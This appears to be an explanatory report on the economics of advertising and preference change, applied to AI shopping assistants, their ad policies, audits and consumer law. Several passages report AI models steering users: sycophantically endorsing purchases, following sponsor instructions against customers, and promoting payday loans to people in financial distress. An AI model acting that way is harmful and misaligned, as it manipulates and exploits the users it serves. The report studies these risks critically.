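Suppose Ana's sister already buys the coffee, paying £8 for a bag she values at £9. A campaign then raises her valuation to £11, and the seller raises the price to £9. Whether we use her old wants or her new ones, the campaign has cost her £1, the increase in price. By her old wants, her gain has fallen from £1 to nothing. By her new wants, she gains £2 but would have gained £3 at the old price. Her gain seems to grow from £1 to £2 only if we measure the first purchase by her old wants and the second by her new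 ones.

Dixit and Norman concluded that sellers advertise too much in a wide range of plausible circumstances, even if we judge by the wants people have afterwards and count the sellers' profits as a benefit. This is partly because the seller treats the sister's £1 as a return on the campaign, although it only moves from one person to another. A campaign can therefore be profitable without being worthwhile for buyers and sellers together.

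This result is strong because it doesn't depend on distrusting the new tastes. But Carl Shapiro (1980), in a comment also called *Advertising and Welfare*, showed that the analysis fails when there is more than one consumer. It assumes that the people who value the coffee most after the campaign were already getting it before. If Ana wasn't buying it and the campaign makes her want it more than some existing buyers do, the coffee now reaches someone who values it more, a gain that Dixit and Norman had left out.

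### Do tastes change at all?

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, would deny that Ana's tastes had changed. Their title is the old saying that there is no arguing about tastes, which they propose is true because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, don't change and are the same for everyone.

On this view, people's skill and knowledge change while their tastes stay the same. People who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it, which looks like a growing taste. Stigler and Becker suggest that listening trains the ear, so that an hour of music produces more appreciation than it used to. Because the same appreciation now takes less listening time, people consume more of it. They explain heroin in the same way, with the effect reversed. Each dose reduces the euphoria from the next, so a user may take more and more of the drug while enjoying less and less euphoria.

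If Ana's assistant has taught her to notice flavours that she used to miss, the assumption of stable tastes fits her well. She always wanted to enjoy her coffee and has become better at it, so the £9 is a fair measure. But suppose the assistant has wrongly convinced her that this coffee won't keep her awake. Her tastes still haven't changed, but part of the £9 comes from a false belief. Assuming stable tastes therefore means choosing between two sets of beliefs instead of two sets of wants, which is an improvement because beliefs can be true or false.

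It helps less when the assistant has neither taught Ana a skill nor told her anything false. Perhaps she just associates the coffee with pleasant morning conversations. We could call this a new skill at enjoying that brand, but we could describe almost any change in buying that way. Stigler and Becker admit they can't prove their assumption directly and defend it by how much behaviour it explains. That may be a good reason to use it to predict what Ana will buy, but it doesn't show that she has gained £1.

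### A worked example with one seller

The choice of measure also affects how harmful precise influence looks. In *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (2024, revised September 2025), Dai and Koh model a single seller facing many consumers, with online advertising and AI models in mind. Someone can pay to raise what each consumer is willing to pay, and the seller then sets one price for everybody.

Suppose the product is a cup of coffee that costs nothing to make. Consumers' valuations are spread evenly between £0 and £1, and raising one person's valuation from £x to £y costs £2(y − x)². A 10p increase costs 2p, and a 50p increase costs 50p. The population has size 1, so each total below is also the average gain per person.

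Without influence, a share 1 − p of consumers buy at price p, and the seller earns p(1 − p). Earnings are highest at p = 1/2. Buyers' valuations then exceed the price by between 0 and 1/2, so their total gain is ½ × (1/2)² = 1/8.

**The seller raises every valuation equally.** This is roughly what broadcast advertising does. If every valuation rises by d, the seller earns

p(1 + d − p) − 2d².

The best price is (1 + d)/2, which makes the profit (1 + d)²/4 − 2d². Profit is highest at d = 1/7, so the price is 4/7. Everyone whose original valuation was at least 3/7 buys. Measured by their later wants, the buyers' total gain is ½ × (4/7)² = 8/49. Measured by their earlier wants, each buyer gains 1/7 less, so the total is 8/49 − (1/7 × 4/7) = 4/49.

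**The seller raises each valuation separately.** The seller now spends nothing on people who would buy anyway, and raises the others exactly to the price and no further. Persuading someone is worthwhile as long as it costs no more than the price they will pay. If s is the largest increase worth paying for, then 2s² = p. The seller earns

p(1 − p + s) − ⅔s³ = 2s² + (4/3)s³ − 4s⁴,

which is highest when 4s² = 1 + s. This gives s = (1 + √17)/8, or about 0.64, and a price of about 0.82. Everyone with an original valuation above about 0.18 buys.

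Measured by later wants, only people who already valued the coffee at more than 0.82 gain anything, and their total gain is ½ × (0.18)², or about 0.016. The people the seller persuaded gain nothing, because they pay exactly what the coffee is now worth to them. Measured by their earlier wants, they overpay by up to 0.64 each, and their total loss is ½ × (0.64)², or about 0.205. Adding the other buyers' gain of 0.016 brings the overall total to about −0.189.

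**The same precision also helps consumers.** Now suppose someone else controls the influence and tries to make consumers as well off as possible by their earlier wants, after subtracting the cost of the influence. The influencer does this by getting the seller to charge less. The seller can always earn 1/4 by charging 1/2, so it will accept a lower price only if enough people buy. At the best price for this goal, about 0.27, 94% of consumers must buy. The influencer therefore persuades people with valuations between about 0.06 and 0.27. By their earlier wants, these people together lose about 0.021, while people with higher valuations gain a total of about 0.269 from the low price. The net gain is 0.248, before subtracting the influence's cost of about 0.006.

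Dai and Koh give the prices and the total for the case without influence. The other totals are derived here from their assumptions.

| Influence | Price | Share who buy | Consumers' total gain, before-influence measure | Consumers' total gain, after-influence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Seller raises all valuations equally | 0.57 | 57% | 0.082 | 0.163 |
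| Seller raises each valuation separately | 0.82 | 82% | −0.189 | 0.016 |
| Same precision, used for consumers | 0.27 | 94% | 0.248 | 0.269 |

Whether broadcast advertising helps or harms consumers depends on which measure we use. By every measure, though, precise influence leaves consumers worse off than no influence when the seller controls it, and better off when it serves them. So in this example, we don't need to settle which wants count before worrying about a seller that can persuade each person separately. The seller's profit, after paying for the influence, rises from 0.25 to about 0.50.

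Even broadcast advertising appears to benefit people only when we measure their gain before the campaign by their earlier wants and their gain after it by their later wants, a comparison Dixit and Norman warned against. The gain rises from 0.125 to 0.163 partly because people want the coffee more. If we use their later wants throughout, the original buyers would have gained 0.196 at the original price of 0.50, so the campaign lowers the total to 0.163. The same calculation for separate persuasion gives a fall from 0.176 to 0.016. Comparing 0.125 with 0.163 makes sense only if the advertising itself adds value to the coffee, as in the view that Bagwell calls complementary.

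Some of these results hold well beyond the example. Dai and Koh prove that when high valuations are rarer than low ones, a seller who can persuade people separately charges more than one who can't, and consumers are worse off judged by what they want after the influence. They are also worse off judged by what they wanted before it, provided that separate persuasion doesn't reduce the number of sales.

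The model probably exaggerates what assistants can do today. It assumes that no other coffee competes and that the persuader knows every buyer's valuation and can change it by an exact amount. Dai and Koh describe it as a limiting case. The experiments with assistants kept prices fixed, so they don't show whether sellers would charge more if assistants became more persuasive.

Even in the last row, about a fifth of consumers buy coffee they didn't think was worth the price, which lets others buy it cheaply. Ana could reasonably object to an assistant that did this to her, even if consumers as a group gained.

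### Earlier wants may be ignorant, and later ones implanted

The before-influence measure seems safer for anyone worried about manipulation, but it assumes that what Ana wanted before determines what is good for her. She may have valued the coffee at £6 only because she had never tried it. By this measure, nobody could benefit from discovering that they like something more than they expected.

We can easily fix part of this problem by asking what Ana would have paid beforehand if she had known the relevant facts. Dai and Koh do something similar when they extend their model to let consumers learn how well a product suits them, separately from being persuaded to want it more. In that model, if information is free and the gain is measured by what consumers wanted before the influence, someone acting for them should give them some information and not persuade them at all.

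A seller, by contrast, should keep people ignorant of how well the product suits them and make all of them want it more. In the coffee example, everyone would start by valuing a cup at the average of 0.50, and the seller would raise that value to 0.75 and charge the same amount. Everyone would buy, gaining nothing when measured by their later wants and losing an average of 0.25 when measured by their earlier ones.

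People can't always learn from facts alone what they will come to like. Hayek had to read Trollope to acquire a taste for him, and no description of the novels would have fully replaced reading them. When a child who would rather play football learns to read instead, she gives up something she wants for something she doesn't yet want. If we judge only by her earlier wants, much of her education is a loss.

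Using later wants avoids this problem, but it lets a persuader raise the measured gain just by persuading people more thoroughly. People buy the coffee only if they have come to value it at its price or more, so this measure can never show that a buyer would have been better off not buying.

Education is a difficult case for anyone who wants to reject all implanted wants, because it implants wants too. A child who learns to read can enjoy books from thousands of authors, including ones her teacher dislikes, whereas someone who learns to love one brand of coffee can satisfy that want only by paying its maker. But this is a difference of degree, since schools also teach loyalty to particular things, and a salesperson working for commission can leave someone with a lifelong love of running. The persuader's motive is a reason to examine the new want, but it doesn't determine the want's value.

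An advertising campaign has a launch date, but Ana's assistant advises her continually, so it may be unclear when "before" was. Suppose her valuation of the coffee starts at £6 and rises by 50p a month, so that she first buys a bag at £8 after four months. She loses 50p by her valuation a month earlier, but £2 by her valuation at the start. Going back to the start shows the total influence more clearly, but over a longer period more of the change will have come from other people and from her own experience. The older wants also came from persuasion, as Demsetz pointed out about advertising.

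Someone who can't decide between the measures could weight each by the probability that it is right. In the coffee example, if we accept the comparison between 0.125 and 0.163, broadcast advertising harms consumers when the before-influence measure has a weight above about 47%. Separate persuasion by the seller harms them at any weight. Dai and Koh also consider the more cautious approach of judging each plan by whichever measure makes it look worse. In their model this is always the before-influence measure, because influence only raises valuations. They don't endorse either measure, but they think increasingly precise persuasion gives economists more reason to doubt that choices reveal welfare.

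### When a choice shouldn't count

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid deciding between a person's earlier and later wants by relying only on the person's choices. They treat one option as clearly better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If Ana picks coffee A when the assistant promotes A, and coffee B when it promotes B, neither is clearly better for her. This seems right, but it leaves open whether her earlier or later wants should measure the gain.

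Bernheim and Rangel would not count a choice as evidence of what a person wants if the person overlooked some of the options, forgot relevant facts or wrongly predicted the consequences. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before crossing the road and step in front of a car coming from the right. These visitors misunderstood their options, so their behaviour when they do notice the traffic is a better guide to what they want. Evidence for excluding a choice could come from psychology or brain science, but also from a simple test of what the person knew.

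Counting only the choices of people who understood the relevant facts works well for the index funds. An investor who picked the worse fund on a chatbot's advice could take a short quiz about the fees. If she got the sums wrong, her choice would be poor evidence of what she wanted. The method might also apply to a runner who heard ten good things about one shoe and never learned that a more suitable one existed.

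Excluding choices based on a misunderstanding doesn't help with Ana's coffee. She chose B in January and chooses A in June, but she knows the price, has tasted the alternatives and misunderstood nothing either time, so there is no reason to exclude either choice. Bernheim and Rangel would accept that her choices are ambiguous, which is honest but doesn't protect her from a gradual change in taste.

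They also discuss ignoring rare choices and trusting common ones, but point out that unusual conditions are sometimes the best for making decisions. If Ana asks an assistant every fortnight and chooses alone once a year, a rule of trusting her common choices would nearly always favour what the assistant recommends.

### Would the person endorse the change?

Another approach is to let Ana judge for herself. We could tell her what the assistant was trying to do, give her the facts it left out, and ask whether she is glad to have acquired the taste. This approach can count education as a gain, since most people who learned to read are glad they did, and it lets someone reject a craving she wishes she didn't have.

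Bernheim and Rangel are sceptical of giving such second thoughts special authority. A person's choice about which of her choices should count is itself made at a particular time and under particular conditions. If it conflicts with the first, we need a reason to trust it more, and asking her again could raise the same question forever. But they do allow a person's own report that she overlooked or misunderstood something to count. On their approach, Ana's regret matters most when she can point to a mistake.

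The eBook study offers a small example of an informed second choice. Most readers who had kept a book after being persuaded still kept it once they knew which titles were sponsored. This suggests that they endorsed their choice.

Readers' choice between the book and a dollar is weak evidence about which wants should count. They couldn't swap the book for the title they might have chosen without the persuasion, and they had learned about the sponsorship but nothing new about the other books. The choice to take the dollar is also hard to interpret. Salvi and colleagues think the readers who switched were reacting against manipulation, so some may have given up a book they still liked because they resented how they had come to choose it. Few readers were much attached to their book, since nearly everyone took the money when a pilot offered $2 instead of $1.

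Readers who used the chatbots were also more satisfied with the experience than those who used search, but they were no more confident that their book was a good fit and no more likely to expect to read it. People can be satisfied with an assistant's help without endorsing what it led them to choose.

The bigger problem is that persuading someone to want something may also lead them to endorse wanting it. If Ana loves the coffee, she will probably be glad that she does, and if she discusses with the same assistant whether she is glad, it can influence her answer too. So we should also ask what she would have endorsed if the assistant had promoted something else. If she would have been equally glad to love any coffee it chose, her endorsement shows that she is content, but not that this coffee was worth more to her than the others. Her endorsement is much better evidence that the assistant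 found a coffee that suits her if she would have kept complaining about most of the others.

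## Whose interests does an assistant serve, and can it work for the buyer?

An advertiser wants Ana to buy its coffee whether or not it suits her. An assistant need not have any such aim, because its provider may earn the same whichever coffee she buys. How much she should worry about the assistant steering her therefore depends partly on who pays the provider, and for what.

Suppose she asks which washing machine to buy, and machine B would suit her better than machine A.

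- If the maker of A pays the provider for each sale, the provider earns more when the assistant recommends A. The experiments with books and index funds imitated this arrangement.
- If the provider sells advertising space beside the answer, it earns money when Ana sees or clicks an advertisement. The answer can recommend B while the advertisement promotes A.
- If Ana pays a subscription, the provider earns money when she renews it, and has no direct reason to care which machine she buys.
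- Even if nobody pays for influence, the assistant may favour A because of how the provider trained it, or because Ana hinted that she liked A and the assistant tends to agree with people.

One product can combine several of these. ChatGPT shows ads on its cheaper plans but not on its more expensive ones, and the same training may shape the answers on both.

### Advertising policies in late 2026

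OpenAI published its advertising rules in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) before it sold any advertisements. It promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would label advertisements and keep them separate, and that it would always offer a way to avoid them.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, with adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the system matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the person's past chats and their earlier responses to ads. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks. People on the free plan can refuse ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

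By 21 October, ChatGPT's advertisements had spread to 89 countries. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports over 100,000 advertisers so far and more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. According to The Standard, advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August.

That is only about 83 cents a year for each weekly user, while a Go subscriber pays $96. But AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* mentions a goal of $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030, or about $83 for each of today's users. OpenAI gives up little by keeping its rule now, but could give up much more in four years.

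Other companies have made different choices. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) collected the official policies as of May 2026.

| Assistant | Advertising | Stated position on answers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (free and Go) | Below the answer | Advertisements do not influence answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer, chosen using the whole session's conversation | Advertisements are separate, and an "ad voice" explains their connection to the conversation |
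| Google AI Overviews | Above, below and in some countries within the overview | Advertisements come from Google's existing auctions |
| Meta AI | Chats may personalise advertisements on Meta's other services | No paid placement in answers disclosed |
| Claude | None | Advertisers do not influence answers |

In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic accepts that advertising helps people discover products and pays for free services, but thinks an assistant with advertisements could not act unambiguously in its users' interests.

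Google, by contrast, has been expanding advertising in AI Mode, its conversational search. Sood's *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (2026) reports that in October Google extended the advertisements to ten more countries, including India and Canada. In the United States, they can now also appear when someone asks a follow-up question. Google promises to label them clearly. Its separate Gemini app had no advertisements in April, but according to Android Authority's *Gemini’s clean chat interface may not stay ad-free for long* (2026), Google's position had shifted in three months from "no plans" to "open-minded".

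Amazon earns money from products and advertising, and has a shopping assistant in its own store. It also has a stake in a rival's assistant. TuttoAndroid's *OpenAI lancia gli Sponsored Agents* (2026) reports that advertisers have been able to buy space in ChatGPT through Amazon's advertising system since 10 September.

A company can abandon a stated policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertisements and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. By November 2025, he was no longer completely opposed to advertisements, but said that letting advertisers pay for a higher ranking in the answers would be "catastrophic". OpenAI has since begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT, but has not introduced paid ranking.

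### Does OpenAI keep its rule?

OpenAI promises that advertisements don't influence answers, but there doesn't seem to be a published independent test of this claim.

Some of the evidence from the company is reassuring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes one system that writes the reply and another that looks for advertisements matching the conversation. If this works as described, an advertiser can't pay to change a particular answer. OpenAI also reported in March that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but those measures would also stay the same if people trusted biased answers.

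Separate systems don't remove every incentive. Since May, advertisers have been able to pay by the click (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). Ana has little reason to click on anything if the answer tells her exactly which washing machine to buy, so an answer that leaves the question slightly open may earn more. A company that considered revenue when choosing between versions of a model could end up with less decisive answers without anyone planning it. This is only a possibility, and nothing published suggests that OpenAI does it.

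Qiu and Mei define commercial influence in a way that shows what a proper test would need. It is the difference

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

where x is a product, u is the user's preferences, c is the conversation, π is the commercial arrangement and ∅ is the absence of one. In words, it is the chance that the assistant recommends machine A under the arrangement, minus the chance that it would have done so without it. An outsider normally sees only one side of this subtraction. OpenAI could measure both by switching advertising off for a random group of users and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

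Outsiders would also struggle to detect advertising's influence because the answers vary so much. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, three times each. The recommended products often changed when they repeated a question. Suppose a brand normally appears in 30% of answers and advertising raises this to 33%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard, an auditor would need about 3,800 answers with advertising and as many without. Their audit collected 1,536 answers in total, and it wasn't designed to test the effect of advertisements.

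Auditors have to test the version of ChatGPT that shoppers use, even if the version OpenAI offers to software developers would be quicker to test. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to both versions moments apart, the websites shown as sources overlapped by only 12%.

### When the advertiser supplies the assistant

In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of a different kind of advertisement, called Sponsored Agents. Someone who clicks one can start a conversation with an AI agent sponsored by the business. TuttoAndroid gives the example of a person looking at a dining table who asks the agent whether it would fit the room and how to look after the finish. The first advertisers, all in the United States, include Wayfair, Best Buy, Lowe's and Angi, which finds local tradespeople. Someone discussing a dripping tap can book a plumber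 through Angi without leaving ChatGPT.

The advertiser chooses the information the agent relies on, such as a product list or help pages, according to AdExchanger. Advertisers can also write instructions for the agent and have it collect customers' details, according to MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click*, which described the tools before the announcement.

A sponsored agent has much the same job as a salesperson in a furniture shop, who isn't expected to recommend another shop's table. OpenAI says that it labels conversations with sponsored agents and separates them from ChatGPT's own answers, and Ana has to click before the conversation starts. A real seller can then use the tactics from the eBook experiment, but a sponsored agent is easier to recognise than an assistant that seems neutral and is paid to sell.

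A shopper who has been getting advice from ChatGPT may not notice when, a few taps later, she is reading similar prose in the same app from an agent that works for Wayfair. The experiments on disclosure suggest that a small label may not be enough to make her careful.

Ana could, however, get the missing second opinion by leaving the sponsored conversation and asking ChatGPT whether the table is overpriced. Salespeople in shops have rarely had to compete with a free adviser that the customer could consult seconds later. Whether this protects her depends on OpenAI keeping ChatGPT's ordinary answers independent, including answers about its advertisers.

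Advertising may also bring rival sellers back. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* describes a test in which several advertisers share one placement. This is closer to Hayek's picture of competing producers, but the ads appear below the answer, and Ana may have made up her mind before she reaches them.

### Shaping wants without being paid

An assistant that carries no advertising can still change what people want. The designers of ChatGPT and Gemini have made them recommend things in different ways. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that among answers that named a product or brand, 79% of ChatGPT's stated a first-person preference, such as "my pick", compared with 7% of Gemini's and 2% of AI Overviews'. ChatGPT called some product the best in 73% of these answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews.

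The audit didn't measure what shoppers did next, but an assistant that says "my pick is machine A" probably influences more people than one that lists four machines. If so, a choice of tone that no manufacturer paid for affects what people buy. The sources matter too. OpenAI and Google both have agreements to get current material from Reddit, so their assistants may be more likely to tell Ana about a washing machine that Reddit's users like.

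The tendency to please works differently. Companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. Suppose Ana says she has rather fallen for a £900 espresso machine. An agreeable assistant will find reasons to buy it. If she had mentioned a £60 coffee pot, it might have found reasons to buy that instead. The assistant is only giving her better arguments for a passing fancy. This is still steering, even though no seller chose the outcome, because the recommendation depends on her approval rather than on the machine's value to her.

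An assistant that pleases people could also make them want more things overall. Someone who asks about an espresso machine usually hopes to hear reasons to buy one, and an assistant optimized for good ratings has little incentive to suggest keeping the old kettle. Galbraith's worry about how much people want in total could then apply even if no producer influenced the advice.

Subscriptions don't solve this. A provider that depends on renewals also benefits when customers feel pleased, at least until the espresso machine goes unused. Hayek's reply doesn't quite cover the case either. He denied that producers could "deliberately" determine wants, but here nobody is trying to determine Ana's wants, though she may spend just as much.

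Sellers can exploit an assistant's accidental biases without paying its provider. Qiu and Mei cite research in which AI shopping agents favoured products in certain positions on the page and gave weight to a platform's endorsement. Sellers could gain market share just by rewriting their product descriptions. Qiu and Mei point out that this kind of exploitation calls for better security, whereas paid influence calls for disclosure, and a company that favours its own products is a matter for competition law.

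### The assistant as the buyer's agent

So far this report has mostly presented the assistant as a danger to buyers, but an assistant could also strengthen them more than any earlier technology has. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) sets out the economic case. Much of the effort of shopping goes into finding sellers, reading terms, comparing offers and haggling, and software can do all of this very cheaply.

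Stigler's account of search shows how much this might be worth. Suppose shops charge anywhere from £300 to £400 for the same washing machine, with every price equally likely. If Ana checks two shops, the lower price will be about £333 on average. If an assistant checks fifty for her, the lowest price will be about £302 on average, so she saves about £31 and the afternoon she would have spent checking shops.

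Shahidi and colleagues expect the largest gains where companies profit from customers' mistakes. Many people choose a phone contract that doesn't suit the number of calls they make. An assistant that knows how much Ana uses her phone can do the calculation, as the model in the fund experiment could when nobody told it to promote a fund. It would also ignore a countdown clock or a flattering photograph. If enough buyers had such help, companies would earn less from confusing people and more from making things people want, which is what consumer sovereignty was supposed to mean.

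The benefits may be smaller than this. Many economists predicted that the internet would make shops charge similar prices, and it mostly didn't. Companies found ways to make offers hard to compare. When products differ, easier search can even raise prices, because people find something that suits them better and will pay more for it. A cleverly written description may still mislead an assistant that ignores countdown clocks.

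Whose interests an assistant serves also depends on who supplies it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which the buyer takes from shop to shop, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a shop lends to its customers. The shop's agent has information about the shop's stock and works smoothly, but it may steer people towards products the shop prefers, and the shop has no reason to have it mention competitors. The buyer's own agent can compare shops, but they may slow it down or block it.

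### Can a buyer's instruction remove the bias?

If an assistant is working for someone else, Ana could try telling it to work for her. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with twelve models acting as travel assistants. The site's instructions named certain airlines as sponsors and encouraged the model to favour them. A customer flying to Mumbai could take a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one for $500 to $700.

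In some conversations, the researchers added a short request to the customer's message. The table shows how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the customer added | Ten open-weight models | Two older OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
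| List the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

This is encouraging because anybody can type such a request. Such a request also had more effect than changing the site's own instructions. When Maier and colleagues used those instructions to tell GPT-4o to serve only the customer, it still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time.

But the two requests to pick the cheapest flight make the test rather easy, because the sponsored flight costs about twice as much and can't satisfy them. The request to disregard the sponsors better tests whether a customer can remove the bias itself, and it worked nearly as well. Even so, the models were given both flights. If a provider removed the cheaper flight from the list beforehand, no request would bring it back. A table would also help less with choosing novels or running shoes.

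The people who most need protection are the least likely to ask for it. In another part of the study, a customer described financial distress, and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest. The OpenAI models promoted them in all 200 conversations, and the other models did in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues don't think teaching people to write better requests would solve this, because someone in financial distress can't easily shop around.

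All of this was a simulation, mostly with models that were small or old by late 2026. It shows that some models will follow a company's instructions against a customer's interests, but not whether ChatGPT receives such instructions.

### Can users leave a provider that steers them?

Defenders of the market have a good reply to much of this. Sellers may not compete within a conversation, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for users. A provider that exploits its users' trust for profit should lose them to one that doesn't. Hayek's argument then still applies, but to competition among providers instead of sellers.

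This works only if people notice the steering, and the eBook experiment gives a rough idea of how often they do. Compared with neutral chat, open persuasion raised the share of readers choosing a sponsored title by 34 percentage points and the share noticing any bias by about 12. If a quarter of the people who newly notice the bias left for good, and each departure cost the provider £60 in future profit (both figures are invented), steering 100 users would produce 34 extra sales and drive away about three people, a loss of roughly £174. Steering would then be profitable if the commission on each sale were more than about £5.

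With concealed persuasion, the assistant makes 14 extra sales and loses about one user, so steering is profitable when each extra sale earns more than roughly £4. A £7 book won't earn that much, but a washing machine or a mortgage could easily earn more. The threat of losing users may protect Ana best when she buys cheap things often, which is also when her own experience protects her best.

The calculation leaves out the chance that a journalist or an auditor will notice the steering even if Ana doesn't. One convincing exposé could warn a billion people, so a provider with a reputation to lose might refuse even a very large commission. But this market safeguard depends on outsiders being able to catch the provider, and a slight bias is hard to prove because ChatGPT's answers vary.

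People also need a better assistant to switch to. Switching is easier than it was for most earlier products, and plenty of people already use more than one assistant. But a new assistant won't have the details about Ana's thin walls or her son's eczema unless she can transfer the old one's memory. Price also matters. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* cites an early 2025 estimate that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it. People who want free advice without advertisements have fewer assistants to choose from than a year ago, although Claude is still one of them.

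Competition between providers could even make things worse. The credit rating agencies competed too, but for the business of the sellers they rated. Providers now compete for advertisers as well as users, and an advertiser unhappy with one assistant can move its budget to another. This needn't corrupt the answers, since newspapers that firmly separate reporters from advertising staff have sometimes kept advertisers from influencing their coverage. But we can learn little from the number of competitors without knowing whose money they are competing for.

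### What the law requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble adds that ordinary, lawful advertising practices don't in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

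Most of the steering in the experiments would probably escape this ban. Steering Ana to a coffee worth £1 less to her than another isn't significant harm. The Act also mentions harm to groups, though, so a lawyer might argue that a million such losses add up. Another part of Article 5 prohibits exploiting people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. An assistant that pushed payday loans on people in financial distress looks like a much stronger case.

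Consumer law on hidden advertising has a lower threshold. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't require proof of significant harm to ban paid promotion disguised as editorial content, or search results that don't clearly disclose payment for a higher ranking. An assistant that recommended machine A because its maker had paid, and didn't say so, would be hard to defend under these rules, though courts may still have to decide how far an AI's answer counts as a search result. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in general terms, which gives some force to companies' voluntary promises. If OpenAI said that advertisements didn't influence answers when they did, that statement could itself be deceptive.

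The EU may soon make such promises easier to check. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI will have to assess risks to consumers, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. These duties begin four months after designation, so their results won't appear before 2027.

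None of these laws requires an assistant to act in Ana's interests. They mostly forbid deceiving her, and they hardly restrict an assistant that recommends a well-known brand by default or agrees that she deserves the espresso machine. Some legal scholars, notably Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, have proposed that companies people trust with their data should owe them a duty of loyalty, similar to the one a lawyer owes a client. Bills in the US Congress have included versions of this duty, but none has become federal law.

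A duty of loyalty would cover conduct that disclosure rules miss, because a provider couldn't excuse steering users by disclosing it. But it is hard to decide what loyalty requires when an assistant also shapes what its user wants. A court could easily find it disloyal to recommend the worse index fund for a commission, but it would have much more trouble judging the recommendation of a coffee that Ana has come to love. A narrower duty, never to let a third party's payment change a recommendation, avoids that question and is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic already promise. If they are keeping that promise, making it law would change little for them.
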